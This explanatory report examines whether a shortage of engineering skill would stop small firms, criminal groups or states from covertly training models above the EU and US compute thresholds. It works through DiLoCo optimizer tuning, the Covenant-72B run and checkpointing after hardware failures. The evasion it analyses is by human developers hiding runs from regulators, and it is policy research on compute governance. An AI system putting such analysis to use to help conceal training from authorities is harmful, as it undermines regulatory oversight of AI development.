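# Engineering talent as a limit on covert distributed AI training

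## What a covert distributed run is, and when a shortage binds

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computing power that goes into it. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore attached duties to models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. This amount, called a compute threshold, is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers). A covert run is a training run above a threshold that the developer hides from the authority entitled to know about it.

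Such a developer might use chips at many scattered sites instead of one large data centre. Researchers studying this have mostly asked whether chips, network links and money would allow it. A run also needs engineers who can keep it working, but researchers have done less work on whether a lack of them would stop anyone.

### How training works, and why the chips sit together

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the numbers. The chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the words that really came next, and compute a gradient: for every parameter, the direction and size of a small correction. They apply the corrections and take the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 of these updates, by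 the reckoning in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in the field.)

No single chip could finish training in a useful time, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, the simplest method, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group processes its share of the batch, then all the groups combine their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Developers also split the model itself, placing different layers, or pieces of one layer, on different chips. Those chips must pass intermediate results back and forth during every update.

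This traffic is heavy and constant. Chips in an ordinary run synchronise several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Epoch AI calculated that if someone repeated DeepSeek-V3's training over household connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, with no other changes, one exchange of gradients would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. This is why ordinary runs take place in a single building, with links thousands of times faster than a household's and one maintenance crew that can reach every machine.

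A developer who wants to spread the chips out anyway can pay for a very high-capacity link. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds, and each exchange of data between sites about a quarter of a second. The fibre and switches would cost roughly $410 million, less than 1% of the price of building the data centres, but a company could hardly lay the cable unnoticed.

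The alternative is low-communication training, in which each site (called a learner) trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the learners merge their changes, often in compressed form. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is the best-known family of such methods. The copies drift apart between merges, so somebody has to find settings under which the merged model still improves.

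Either way, the engineering gets harder. Epoch AI lists extra points of failure in the network and more complicated scheduling, synchronisation and checkpointing (saving the run's state so that it can restart after a crash). It expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can find the electricity for one.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Epoch AI and Transformer both call all of this "decentralized" training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes splitting the term, because very different people use the same methods. It calls a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across widely separated pools of chips, and "decentralized" when a community contributes the chips and there is no central coordinator.

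They sort examples by the number of parties and the number of places. xAI trained Grok 3 alone and in one place. OpenAI coordinated several data centres to train GPT-4.5. The start-up Prime Intellect drew on many contributors in many places to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters. The case of many parties with chips in one place remains hypothetical.

Decentralized training is defined more strictly than it is practised. Kryś and colleagues concede that no project has yet done away with central control entirely. Prime Intellect, for example, organised INTELLECT-1. Hardware ownership is an easier test to apply, and more useful for thinking about secrecy. A decentralized project uses hardware owned by strangers, so it has to advertise to recruit them. A covert run would almost certainly be distributed instead, with one organisation in charge of every site.

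Most of the published long-distance runs by small organisations were decentralized, so they are an imperfect guide to a covert run by a single owner. Those teams worked in the open and could ask anyone for help, which a covert team could not. But they also had to cope with unreliable and possibly dishonest contributors, a problem that a single owner mostly avoids. Epoch AI ranks this problem among the three big additional difficulties of training over the internet.

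### The thresholds, and why they depend on visibility

The EU's threshold is the lower of those in force. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the figure unchanged, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* confirms, though the European Commission must revise it when the state of the art requires. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

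California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 operations. This count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law with similar requirements and compulsory independent audits takes effect the same day, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

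What a developer would need to hide depends on the rule. In the EU, a developer of any size that crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission. In New York, a developer below the revenue threshold owes a basic transparency report when it deploys a model, and must report serious safety incidents, so a small group that trained a huge model but never deployed it would have little to declare. The idea of a covert run fits the EU rule best, and would fit a treaty even better. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal by Rahman's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the riskiest AI development, under which states would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22.

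A threshold of this kind assumes that computation is a fair proxy for what a model can do, and that somebody can see the computation happening. In slides on their paper, Kryś and colleagues draw on earlier work to explain that computing power has suited regulators because it is detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. Outsiders can notice large clusters, count the chips and deny them to a buyer, and few firms make or own chips in bulk. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to deliver the computing power for a frontier model, even when they spread the work over several locations.

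Distributing a training run does not by itself hide it as long as only very large organisations can carry one out. That would change if much smaller organisations could train above a threshold on scattered hardware. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will remain far behind the frontier.

### Four actor tiers

How far an organisation could get depends on its resources, which we divide into four levels. The dollar thresholds below are conventions, accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

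| Actor tier | Budget for a run | Organisation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Up to about $1 million | A few people to a few dozen, often part-time, with borrowed or rented hardware | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 |
| Small firm or criminal organisation | About $1 million to $100 million | Paid staff, some specialists, little hardware of its own | Prime Intellect |
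| Well-funded company | From about $100 million into the billions | Hundreds of engineers, with large data centres owned or on lease | OpenAI |
| State programme | As large as the state chooses | Can direct institutions, classify work and wait years for results | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the Falcon models |

The first two are the lower tiers. All four examples worked openly, because no covert run that could serve as an example has come to light. A criminal organisation shares a tier with a start-up because their budgets may be similar, but a start-up can advertise jobs openly.

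Some real projects fall between these categories. The organisers of *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters, rewarded outside peers for contributing computing power, so the size of the run is a poor guide to the organisers' own wealth. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP according to Rahman, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the start-ups working on decentralized training had raised around $145 million in total, including $20 million raised by Prime Intellect.

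### When a shortage binds

An organisation can be short of several things at once, and usually only one of them determines what it can do. Let *C* be the largest run, in FLOP, that an actor's chips could complete in the time available; *M* the largest run its money could pay for; and *P* the largest run its people could carry through to a working model. The largest run within reach, *R*, is then the smallest of the three:

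*R* = min(*C*, *M*, *P*)

The binding constraint is whichever input sets that minimum. It is the only input that raises *R* when increased alone.

A hypothetical start-up has enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough money for 5 × 10^23 and engineers who could handle 10^24. Its largest possible run is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, because chips are the binding limit. Ten excellent recruits might raise *P* to 5 × 10^24, but the largest possible run would stay the same. A second hypothetical firm, perhaps a trading house, has enough chips for 2 × 10^25 and enough money for 3 × 10^25, but no employees who have trained a model across several sites, and a *P* of 10^23. Hiring five experienced engineers who raise *P* to 3 × 10^25 would make its largest possible run 200 times larger and take the firm over the European threshold. A sixth engineer would not increase it further, because chips would then be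 the binding limit.

The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it treats the three inputs as separate, although money buys chips and hires people. An open company short of engineers can often spend money to fix the shortage, but a secret one may find that harder. Second, it treats skill as all or nothing, although much engineering skill is a matter of degree. Goodput is the share of allocated machine time that a run spends on useful training steps. A mediocre team with a goodput of 45% gets half as much training from the same chips as a team with 90%, but a patient actor can make up the difference by using twice the machine time. A lack of skill stops an actor only if it makes the run fail outright, for instance because the merged model stops improving or because crashes come faster than the team can recover from them.

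### The claim under test

The idea that skill might be the barrier rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The concept comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. In model training, an engineer with tacit knowledge might look at a wobble in the error curve and know whether to wait or go back to yesterday's checkpoint. Tacit knowledge generally moves with the people who have it, whereas a trade secret can spread through one leaked document because its owner could write it down but chooses not to publish it.

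The claim under test is that a lack of this skill, rather than a lack of chips or money, keeps the lower tiers from training above a compute threshold *T*. In symbols, *P* < *T* while *C* and *M* are both at least *T*. This is a stronger claim than that good engineers are rare. If a small group has too few chips to reach 10^25 FLOP, its lack of engineers adds no protection.

Nobody seems to have argued this claim in full, though parts of it appear in related debates. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could in a sense "uninvent" the bomb if designers stopped passing that knowledge on. In AI policy, *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the tacit knowledge of smaller companies as an asset for governments to protect. An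 essay in War on the Rocks presents AI talent as something for rival states to keep, attract and target. Neither of these AI policy pieces is about covert training.

Analysts who write about scattered runs mostly assume the engineering skill is available. Epoch AI grants in a footnote that a network of mixed and unreliable machines demands serious engineering, but judges the problem solvable and looks for the limit in computing power. Rahman's model of whether distributed training could defeat the thresholds covers hardware, bandwidth and cost but has no term for engineering skill, which amounts to setting *P* at infinity. Rahman does expect a scattered operation to need a much larger workforce than a single cluster, but the extra people would handle procurement, installation and maintenance, most of which requires no experience training models.

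## Optimizer tuning in low-communication training

Engineers have to choose some settings before a training run starts, because the training process cannot find them. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too high, the model never settles, and if it is too low, the run ends before the model has learned much. Low-communication training needs several more settings, which determine how long the learners train separately and how their changes are combined into one model. If only a few people could choose these well, *P*, the largest run that an actor's people can complete, might be small even for an actor with plenty of chips and money.

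### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided a training run into rounds. Each round has five stages:

1. Every learner starts with an identical copy of the shared model.
2. Each learner takes *H* inner steps on its own portion of the data, without contacting the others. The inner optimizer, which is the rule for turning gradients into updates, is usually AdamW, the standard choice for language models.
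3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its net movement over the round.
4. The learners exchange these differences and average them.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared model, and every learner takes a copy of the result.

The learners use the long-distance links only to exchange differences. All of them must finish their *H* steps before each exchange, although an asynchronous variant, Decoupled DiLoCo, relaxes this requirement.

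Let *θ* be the shared parameters at the start of a round, *θᵢ* the parameters of learner *i* after its *H* inner steps, *k* the number of learners and *η* the outer learning rate. In its simplest form the merge is:

*Δ* = (1/*k*) × Σ (*θ* − *θᵢ*)

new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × *Δ*

Suppose the model has a single parameter with a shared value of 1.00, and two learners end the round at 0.90 and 0.94. Their differences from the shared value are 0.10 and 0.06, so the average difference, *Δ*, is 0.08. An outer rate of 0.7 gives a new shared value of 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.944. An outer rate of 1 gives 0.92, the average of the two learners, and a lower rate moves the shared value only part of the way there.

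Douillard and colleagues also used momentum, which makes each round's movement depend on earlier rounds. The outer optimizer keeps a running total *m*, which it updates each round by multiplying the old total by a constant *β* and adding the new *Δ*. The shared model then moves by *η* × (*Δ* + *β* × *m*), using the updated *m*. With their settings of *η* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.9, the first round of the example gives *m* = 0.08 and a movement of 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.106. This brings the shared value to 0.894, a larger change than either learner made. If the average difference stayed at 0.08 in every later round, the movement would grow towards 0.56 per round, seven times that difference.

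In a real run the differences vary from round to round and partly cancel, so the steps stay much smaller than that. Momentum moves the model faster in directions where the learners' updates keep agreeing, but it also magnifies the effect of an outer learning rate that is too high.

### What each setting does

The number of inner steps, *H*, determines how much data crosses the network. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) estimated the bandwidth needed to train a ten-billion-parameter model with its chips computing half the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 105 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with *H* = 100 needed 1.4.

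A large *H* makes the model worse because the learners drift further apart between merges. Douillard and colleagues tried values from 50 to 2,000 on a small model. Going from 50 to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and raised the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next word, by about 1%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by 2.9%. They chose an *H* of 500.

More learners also make the merged model worse for a given amount of data, though the effect is smaller for larger models. With eight learners, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 3.9% higher than with ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two learners, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

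The two settings make each other worse. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 512 million parameters with DiLoCo on ten billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, and DiLoCo reached these:

| Inner steps per round | 8 learners | 16 learners | 32 learners |
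|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |

The loss of 3.05 in the bottom corner is very poor. In the same experiments, an ordinary run reached 2.91 with a model about a third of the size and roughly an eighth of the computation. A team that picked this combination would have wasted most of its computing power, although the run would have finished without any visible fault.

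The outer optimizer matters too. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging and Adam, a popular optimizer, performed poorly in the outer step, and that momentum with a rate of 0.7 was "very robust". In Sarfi and colleagues' 512-million-parameter model, removing outer momentum raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87, about as much as increasing the inner steps from 15 to 100.

Compression shrinks each exchange further. One method, quantization, rounds every number to a few bits. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect sorted the values into 256 buckets, so that each took 8 bits instead of 32 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Another method, sparsification, sends only some of the numbers, normally the largest, so a small but steady change could go unsent forever. Engineers address this with error feedback, in which each learner stores whatever it left out and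 adds it to the next round's difference. If a parameter's difference is 0.01 every round and the store keeps 95% of its contents each time, the stored amount grows from 0.01 to 0.0195 to about 0.0285, and continues growing until it is large enough to send.

Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's rounds with sparsification and 2-bit quantization. Simply adding sparsification to DiLoCo made the results much worse, and they suspect that outer momentum kept pushing the model along the few large values it had received. They dropped the outer momentum and relied on the error-feedback store instead. With 15 inner steps and eight learners, sending about 3% of the values at 2 bits each gave a loss of 2.70, better than DiLoCo with every value sent (2.76) and close to ordinary training.

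The best share to send depends on the other settings. With eight learners, it was about 3% for 15 inner steps and 25% for 100, the highest share tested in that series. With 32 learners and 100 inner steps, 12.5% did better than 25%. Someone who copied the 3% figure into a run with eight learners and 100 inner steps would have got a loss of 2.96 instead of 2.82.

### How a wrong choice shows in the loss curve

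Engineers monitor a training run mainly through its loss curve, which plots loss against training steps. A healthy curve drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

Some tuning mistakes are easy to spot. When Sarfi and colleagues rounded values to 1 bit instead of 2, the final loss was 4.79 instead of 2.70. Douillard and colleagues found Adam unstable as an outer optimizer until they raised one of its constants. An engineer doesn't need years of experience to see that such a run is failing, but may need some to know which constant to change.

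Spikes are harder to interpret. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, perplexity jumped when learners switched from ordinary training to DiLoCo. A warm-up, or gradual increase in the inner learning rate, caused the jump, and they kept it because it improved the final model. Spikes also appeared when they randomly discarded some learners' updates, but even with half of the updates lost, the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse. Jaghouar and colleagues saw small spikes in the first steps of machines that joined INTELLECT-1 while the others kept training. Training stayed stable, but they still paused the whole run for each newcomer, which took 30 to 60 minutes every few days. An engineer who can't tell harmless spikes from the start of a real failure may waste time or miss the failure.

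The most damaging mistakes may not be visible in the training run itself. If *H* is too large, there are too many learners, or the compression is badly matched to both, the loss curve can still fall smoothly but end higher than it should have. A team would notice only by comparing it with an ordinary run on the same model and data. That comparison takes little compute for a small model, but Sarfi and colleagues write that it is not practically feasible for a model with 72 billion parameters.

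A silent error of this kind can be measured by the extra computation needed to make up for it. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of an ordinary run is proportional to *N* to the power −0.095, where *N* is the number of parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so computation rises with the square of *N*. Making up for a loss that is 1% too high would therefore take 23% more computation. Using the same experiments, Epoch AI estimated that going from one learner to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and that 10,000 learners might need six times the FLOP of a centralised run. The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the experiments used at most eight learners.

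A patient actor can make up for most of these problems with more machine time, so tuning would make *P* low only if a team without rare skill tended to choose settings that ruin the run.

### How much of the tuning is recipe

Whether that happens depends on how well someone can predict good settings before the run. Charles and colleagues at Google tested this systematically by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight learners, always with 30 inner steps per round. For each combination they tried five outer learning rates and a grid of inner learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text in one step), and extended the grid until the best result no longer lay at its edge. They then fitted simple formulas to the best settings.

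The outer learning rate was the easiest to predict. Its best value rose with the number of learners and with *H*, but did not depend on model size from about 335 million parameters upwards. A team can therefore find it on a small model and use it on a large one. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one trial at 335 million parameters takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so a thousand trials would use about a thousandth of the European threshold.

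The best inner learning rate and batch size change with model size in a regular way. According to the fitted formulas, each doubling of the model cuts the best inner learning rate by about 46% and raises the best batch size by about 38%. To test the formulas, Charles and colleagues held out their results for 2.4 billion parameters and predicted them from the smaller models. The predicted loss was off by about 1% on average. The predicted learning rate and batch size were off by about 20%, which is less than the gap between neighbouring values in their grid.

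They then used the formulas, with no further tuning, to train models of four and ten billion parameters. At ten billion, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.086 with two learners and 2.096 with four, against 2.090 for ordinary training. The choice of formula made some difference. For a single learner, a formula fitted separately to each number of learners gave a loss of 2.103, while one fitted to all of them together gave 2.086. At the exchange rate above, picking the wrong formula would have required a little under a fifth more computation.

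Later results on SparseLoCo also suggest that settings carry over between models. Sarfi and colleagues tuned settings on ordinary models and applied them unchanged to a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token. The model reached a loss of 2.741, practically the same as the 2.739 of a specially tuned ordinary run and better than the 2.803 of a specially tuned DiLoCo run.

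This is strong evidence that tuning is largely a matter of following a recipe, at least in the range these experiments covered. A competent team using the published formulas, which are freely available, would probably get within a per cent or two of the best possible loss. Model design also now replaces part of the skill. Charles and colleagues included two published techniques that make training more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate, and anyone can copy those as well.

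However, the experiments were much smaller than the runs that matter for oversight. The ten-billion-parameter test took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the European threshold. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run at the threshold would train a model of roughly 290 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues also did not combine DiLoCo with heavy compression or test learners joining and leaving during a run, and they calculated training times for idealised networks instead of sending data between distant sites. The formulas may well hold for larger models, since the penalty for splitting up the work shrank as models grew, but a team at the threshold would be relying on a long extrapolation and would have to notice if it failed.

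### Covenant-72B: two corrections in mid-run

The people who trained Covenant-72B were in something like this position. Their model was seven times larger than the largest in the Google tests, they had up to 20 learners, and they compressed far more heavily. Their paper, *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), is therefore a rare record of what engineers decided when the recipe no longer covered their case.

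Each outside peer ran one learner on at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, using SparseLoCo with 30 inner steps per round and an outer learning rate of 1. Each peer sent the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This compressed each block about 146 times, from 131,072 bits to 896. Peers therefore sent 1.6% of the values, a smaller share than worked best in the small-model tests with a comparable number of learners and inner steps, so the organisers presumably accepted a somewhat higher loss to save bandwidth. Peers computed for 20 minutes per round, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time.

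The plan called for the inner learning rate to rise during a short warm-up and then decline along a smooth curve to a tenth of its peak. This schedule assumes a known number of steps, but fewer peers took part than planned, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each round out of a maximum of 20. With 20 peers, one inner step would have covered about 7.9 million tokens, and the main phase of 1.09 trillion tokens would have taken about 139,000 steps. With the average number of peers, it needed about 164,000. If the learning rate had kept falling as planned, it would have reached its lowest point with a good deal of the data left, and the model would have learned little from the rest.

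At around step 80,000 the organisers stopped lowering the learning rate and held it flat for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or nearly a week at the normal pace) before resuming the decline. A good engineer with experience of ordinary training would probably have thought of this. But someone had to notice mid-run that turnout had made the schedule wrong, and then decide when to intervene and for how long.

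The other correction came after the loss and several other measurements stopped improving at about step 110,000. The organisers cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, and report that this helped. Earlier research gave them little reason to expect it. Douillard and colleagues had found no benefit from lowering the outer rate during a run, and explained that the falling inner rate already shrinks the learners' differences. Charles and colleagues kept the outer rate constant in all their runs. In the one-parameter example, a rate of 0.65 would move the shared value from 1.00 to 0.948 instead of 0.92, so a lower rate makes the model follow each round's average less closely. This may have damped noise that 20 heavily compressed updates introduced late in training, although *Covenant-72B* offers no detailed explanation.

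Nobody ran the same model without these decisions, so it is unknown how much they helped. The loss might have started falling again by itself, or a different remedy might have worked better. A mistake probably would not have ruined the run either, because a team that saves regular checkpoints can go back and try something else, though it would lose days of computing. The episode is good evidence that a large low-communication run can need judgement that no formula provided at the time, but weaker evidence that such judgement is rare. The organisers published both corrections, so the next team can try them routinely.

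### Three internet runs compared

If skill in tuning made a large difference to the final model, a comparison of runs by different teams might show it. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Consilience (trained by the start-up Nous Research) were all trained over the internet on similar amounts of text. Consilience used DeMo, in which the learners exchange heavily compressed updates at every step, so unlike DiLoCo it has no *H* or outer learning rate to choose. The scores below come from the Covenant organisers, who tested all three models in the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending for a short passage.

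| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Approximate computation | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Exchange between learners | Every 100 steps, all values at 8 bits | Every step, compressed | Every 30 steps, 1.6% of values at 2 bits |
| MMLU (%) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 |
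| HellaSwag (%) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 |

Covenant-72B scored far higher than Consilience on MMLU. Consilience did no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, while Covenant-72B scored slightly above LLaMA-2-70B (65.6), which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. This gap may not mean that the Covenant team was much better at training models.

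Size alone could account for much of the 34-point gap in MMLU scores between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Meta trained two versions of LLaMA-2 on the same number of tokens, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The smaller model scored 41.7 on MMLU and the larger scored 65.6, a difference of 24 points.

The training data differed as well. Consilience trained on a mixture that included multilingual web text (FineWeb-2) and a large amount of code, neither of which helps much with exam questions in English. The Covenant organisers used filtered web text for almost the whole run, then finished with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. They report that this last phase slightly lowered scores on some simpler tests and raised them on harder ones. Sarfi and colleagues, several of whom are also Covenant organisers, give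 an MMLU score of 61.1 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained with the same method on about one trillion tokens. This is probably the Covenant model before its final phase, though that is not certain. If so, the final phase added six points with a little over 1% of the data.

Consilience was also unfinished. The Covenant organisers describe it as an ongoing run and tested a checkpoint from its first stage, so its score does not show what the team could achieve with a completed model. The organisers made the winning model and so had an interest in the outcome, although they used public checkpoints and the same test procedure for all three models.

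Tuning may still have affected these numbers. The Covenant organisers argue that INTELLECT-1's longer interval of 100 inner steps hurt its performance, and the small-model experiments also suggest this. But INTELLECT-1's score can be explained without bad engineering. Based on test results from INTELLECT-1's developers, Epoch AI judged it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of computation.

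## Keeping a run alive when hardware fails

Good settings help a model learn more from each hour of machine time, but only while the machines work. Chips, cables and servers break throughout a long run, and someone has to get training running again each time. If that took rare skill, *P* would be low even for an actor who followed the published tuning recipes.

### Why one broken chip stops everything

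In an ordinary run, the chips combine their gradients at every step, so each chip waits for all the others. When one stops responding, the step cannot finish. The usual communication software fixes its list of participants at the start and cannot drop one, so the whole cluster has to stop, swap in a healthy machine, rebuild its network connections and load the last checkpoint. It then repeats the work done since that checkpoint.

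In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that rebuilding the connections at Meta took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes.

A larger cluster also fails more often. If chips fail independently of one another:

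time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or to change settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. This is roughly one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would be interrupted unexpectedly about every 49 hours.

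Other runs had quite different failure rates. The figures below for BLOOM and OPT-175B come from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and the figure for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta comes from *TrainMover* (2024). The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the average hours between failures.

| Run | GPUs | Failures | GPU-hours per failure |
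|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 a week (GPU failures only) | 32,000–65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | More than 40 in two weeks | About 8,000 |
| Meta, 1,024-GPU job | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | About 8,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | About 50,000 |
| Meta, recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | About 83,000, if each server holds eight GPUs |

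An average of 49 hours between failures is optimistic for a cluster of about a thousand GPUs, and eight hours is also realistic. Assuming that the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of GPUs can also mislead for very large clusters. Meta's record with 32,000 GPUs implies a failure every 50 minutes with 100,000, but Salpekar and colleagues put the figure at 18 minutes.

### How often to save

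Frequent checkpoints limit the work that a failure destroys, but saving takes time as well. Engineers have used the same rule for this trade-off since long before language models. John Young published it in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006. Let *C* be the time one save takes, *μ* the average time between failures, and *T* the time from one save to the next. (This *C* has nothing to do with the chip limit in the formula for *R*.) Then:

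share of time lost ≈ *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*μ*)

*C*/*T* is the time spent saving. *T*/(2*μ*) is the repeated work, because a failure strikes on average halfway between two saves and costs half an interval. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2 × *μ* × *C*)

With a five-minute save, the rule gives these results:

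| | 16,384 GPUs at Llama 3's rate | 1,024 GPUs at Llama 3's rate | 1,024 GPUs failing every 7.9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 49 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Best interval between saves | 43 minutes | 172 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Share of time lost | About 23% | About 6% | About 15% |

The share of time lost grows with the square root of the number of chips, so a run with sixteen times as many chips loses four times as large a share. This approximation holds only when the time between failures is much longer than the time a save takes, as *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) stresses. With a failure every 18 minutes, five-minute saves would be unworkable.

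The calculation also leaves out the time lost to restarts, which depends even more on the size of the cluster. The developers of Salamandra, a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, had to submit a new job to the queue by hand after every error, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). They still finished models with two and seven billion parameters, on a new cluster that was not yet in regular service when they began. If a person takes four hours on average to notice a crash and restart the run, a cluster that fails every 49 hours would be idle about 7% of the time, and one that fails every 3.1 hours would be idle more than half the time.

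Large companies avoid such losses by automating restarts and making saves much faster. Meta kept Llama 3's effective training time above 90%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), so each save must have delayed training by much less than five minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method built into Megatron, Nvidia's openly available training software, stopped 16,384 GPUs for about 13 seconds per save. At Llama 3's failure rate, that would mean saving every nine minutes and losing about 5% of training time. ByteDance's own method copies the model into ordinary memory while the GPUs keep computing. It delayed training by only about 0.02 seconds per save, so the company could save after every step and lose less than 1% of training time.

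A team can therefore download most of what it needs to fix slow saves. Fast recovery at large scale is harder to obtain, but an actor who uses fewer chips for longer needs less of it. Salpekar and colleagues' GPUs each delivered about 450 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.2 million GPU-hours. Llama 3's failure rate would produce around 120 failures over those GPU-hours, whatever the size of the cluster. With 16,384 GPUs, the failures would all occur within 16 days, and the team would need automatic recovery. With 1,024 GPUs, the run would last eight months and fail once every two days, which a few people taking turns on call could handle.

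The skill needed to keep a run alive therefore grows mainly with the number of chips that must work in step. The comparison somewhat understates the small cluster's difficulties. At the worse rate of one failure per 8,000 GPU-hours, the same run would have about 770 failures, or three a day, which would exhaust a team restarting everything by hand. A less expert team would probably also get less than 450 trillion FLOP per second from each GPU, so its run would take longer.

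### Failures that software can fix, and failures that it cannot

Much of the recovery work is routine. Wan and colleagues call a failure explicit if it comes with an error message or another sign of its source. ByteDance's software usually detects these failures within about a minute and finds the faulty machine within 2 to 15 minutes. It can then remove the machine, bring in a spare and restart from the last save. Across 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a machine flagged by the automatic checks fixed 33% of failures, trying again fixed 23%, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9%. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, the system achieved an effective training time of up to 97%.

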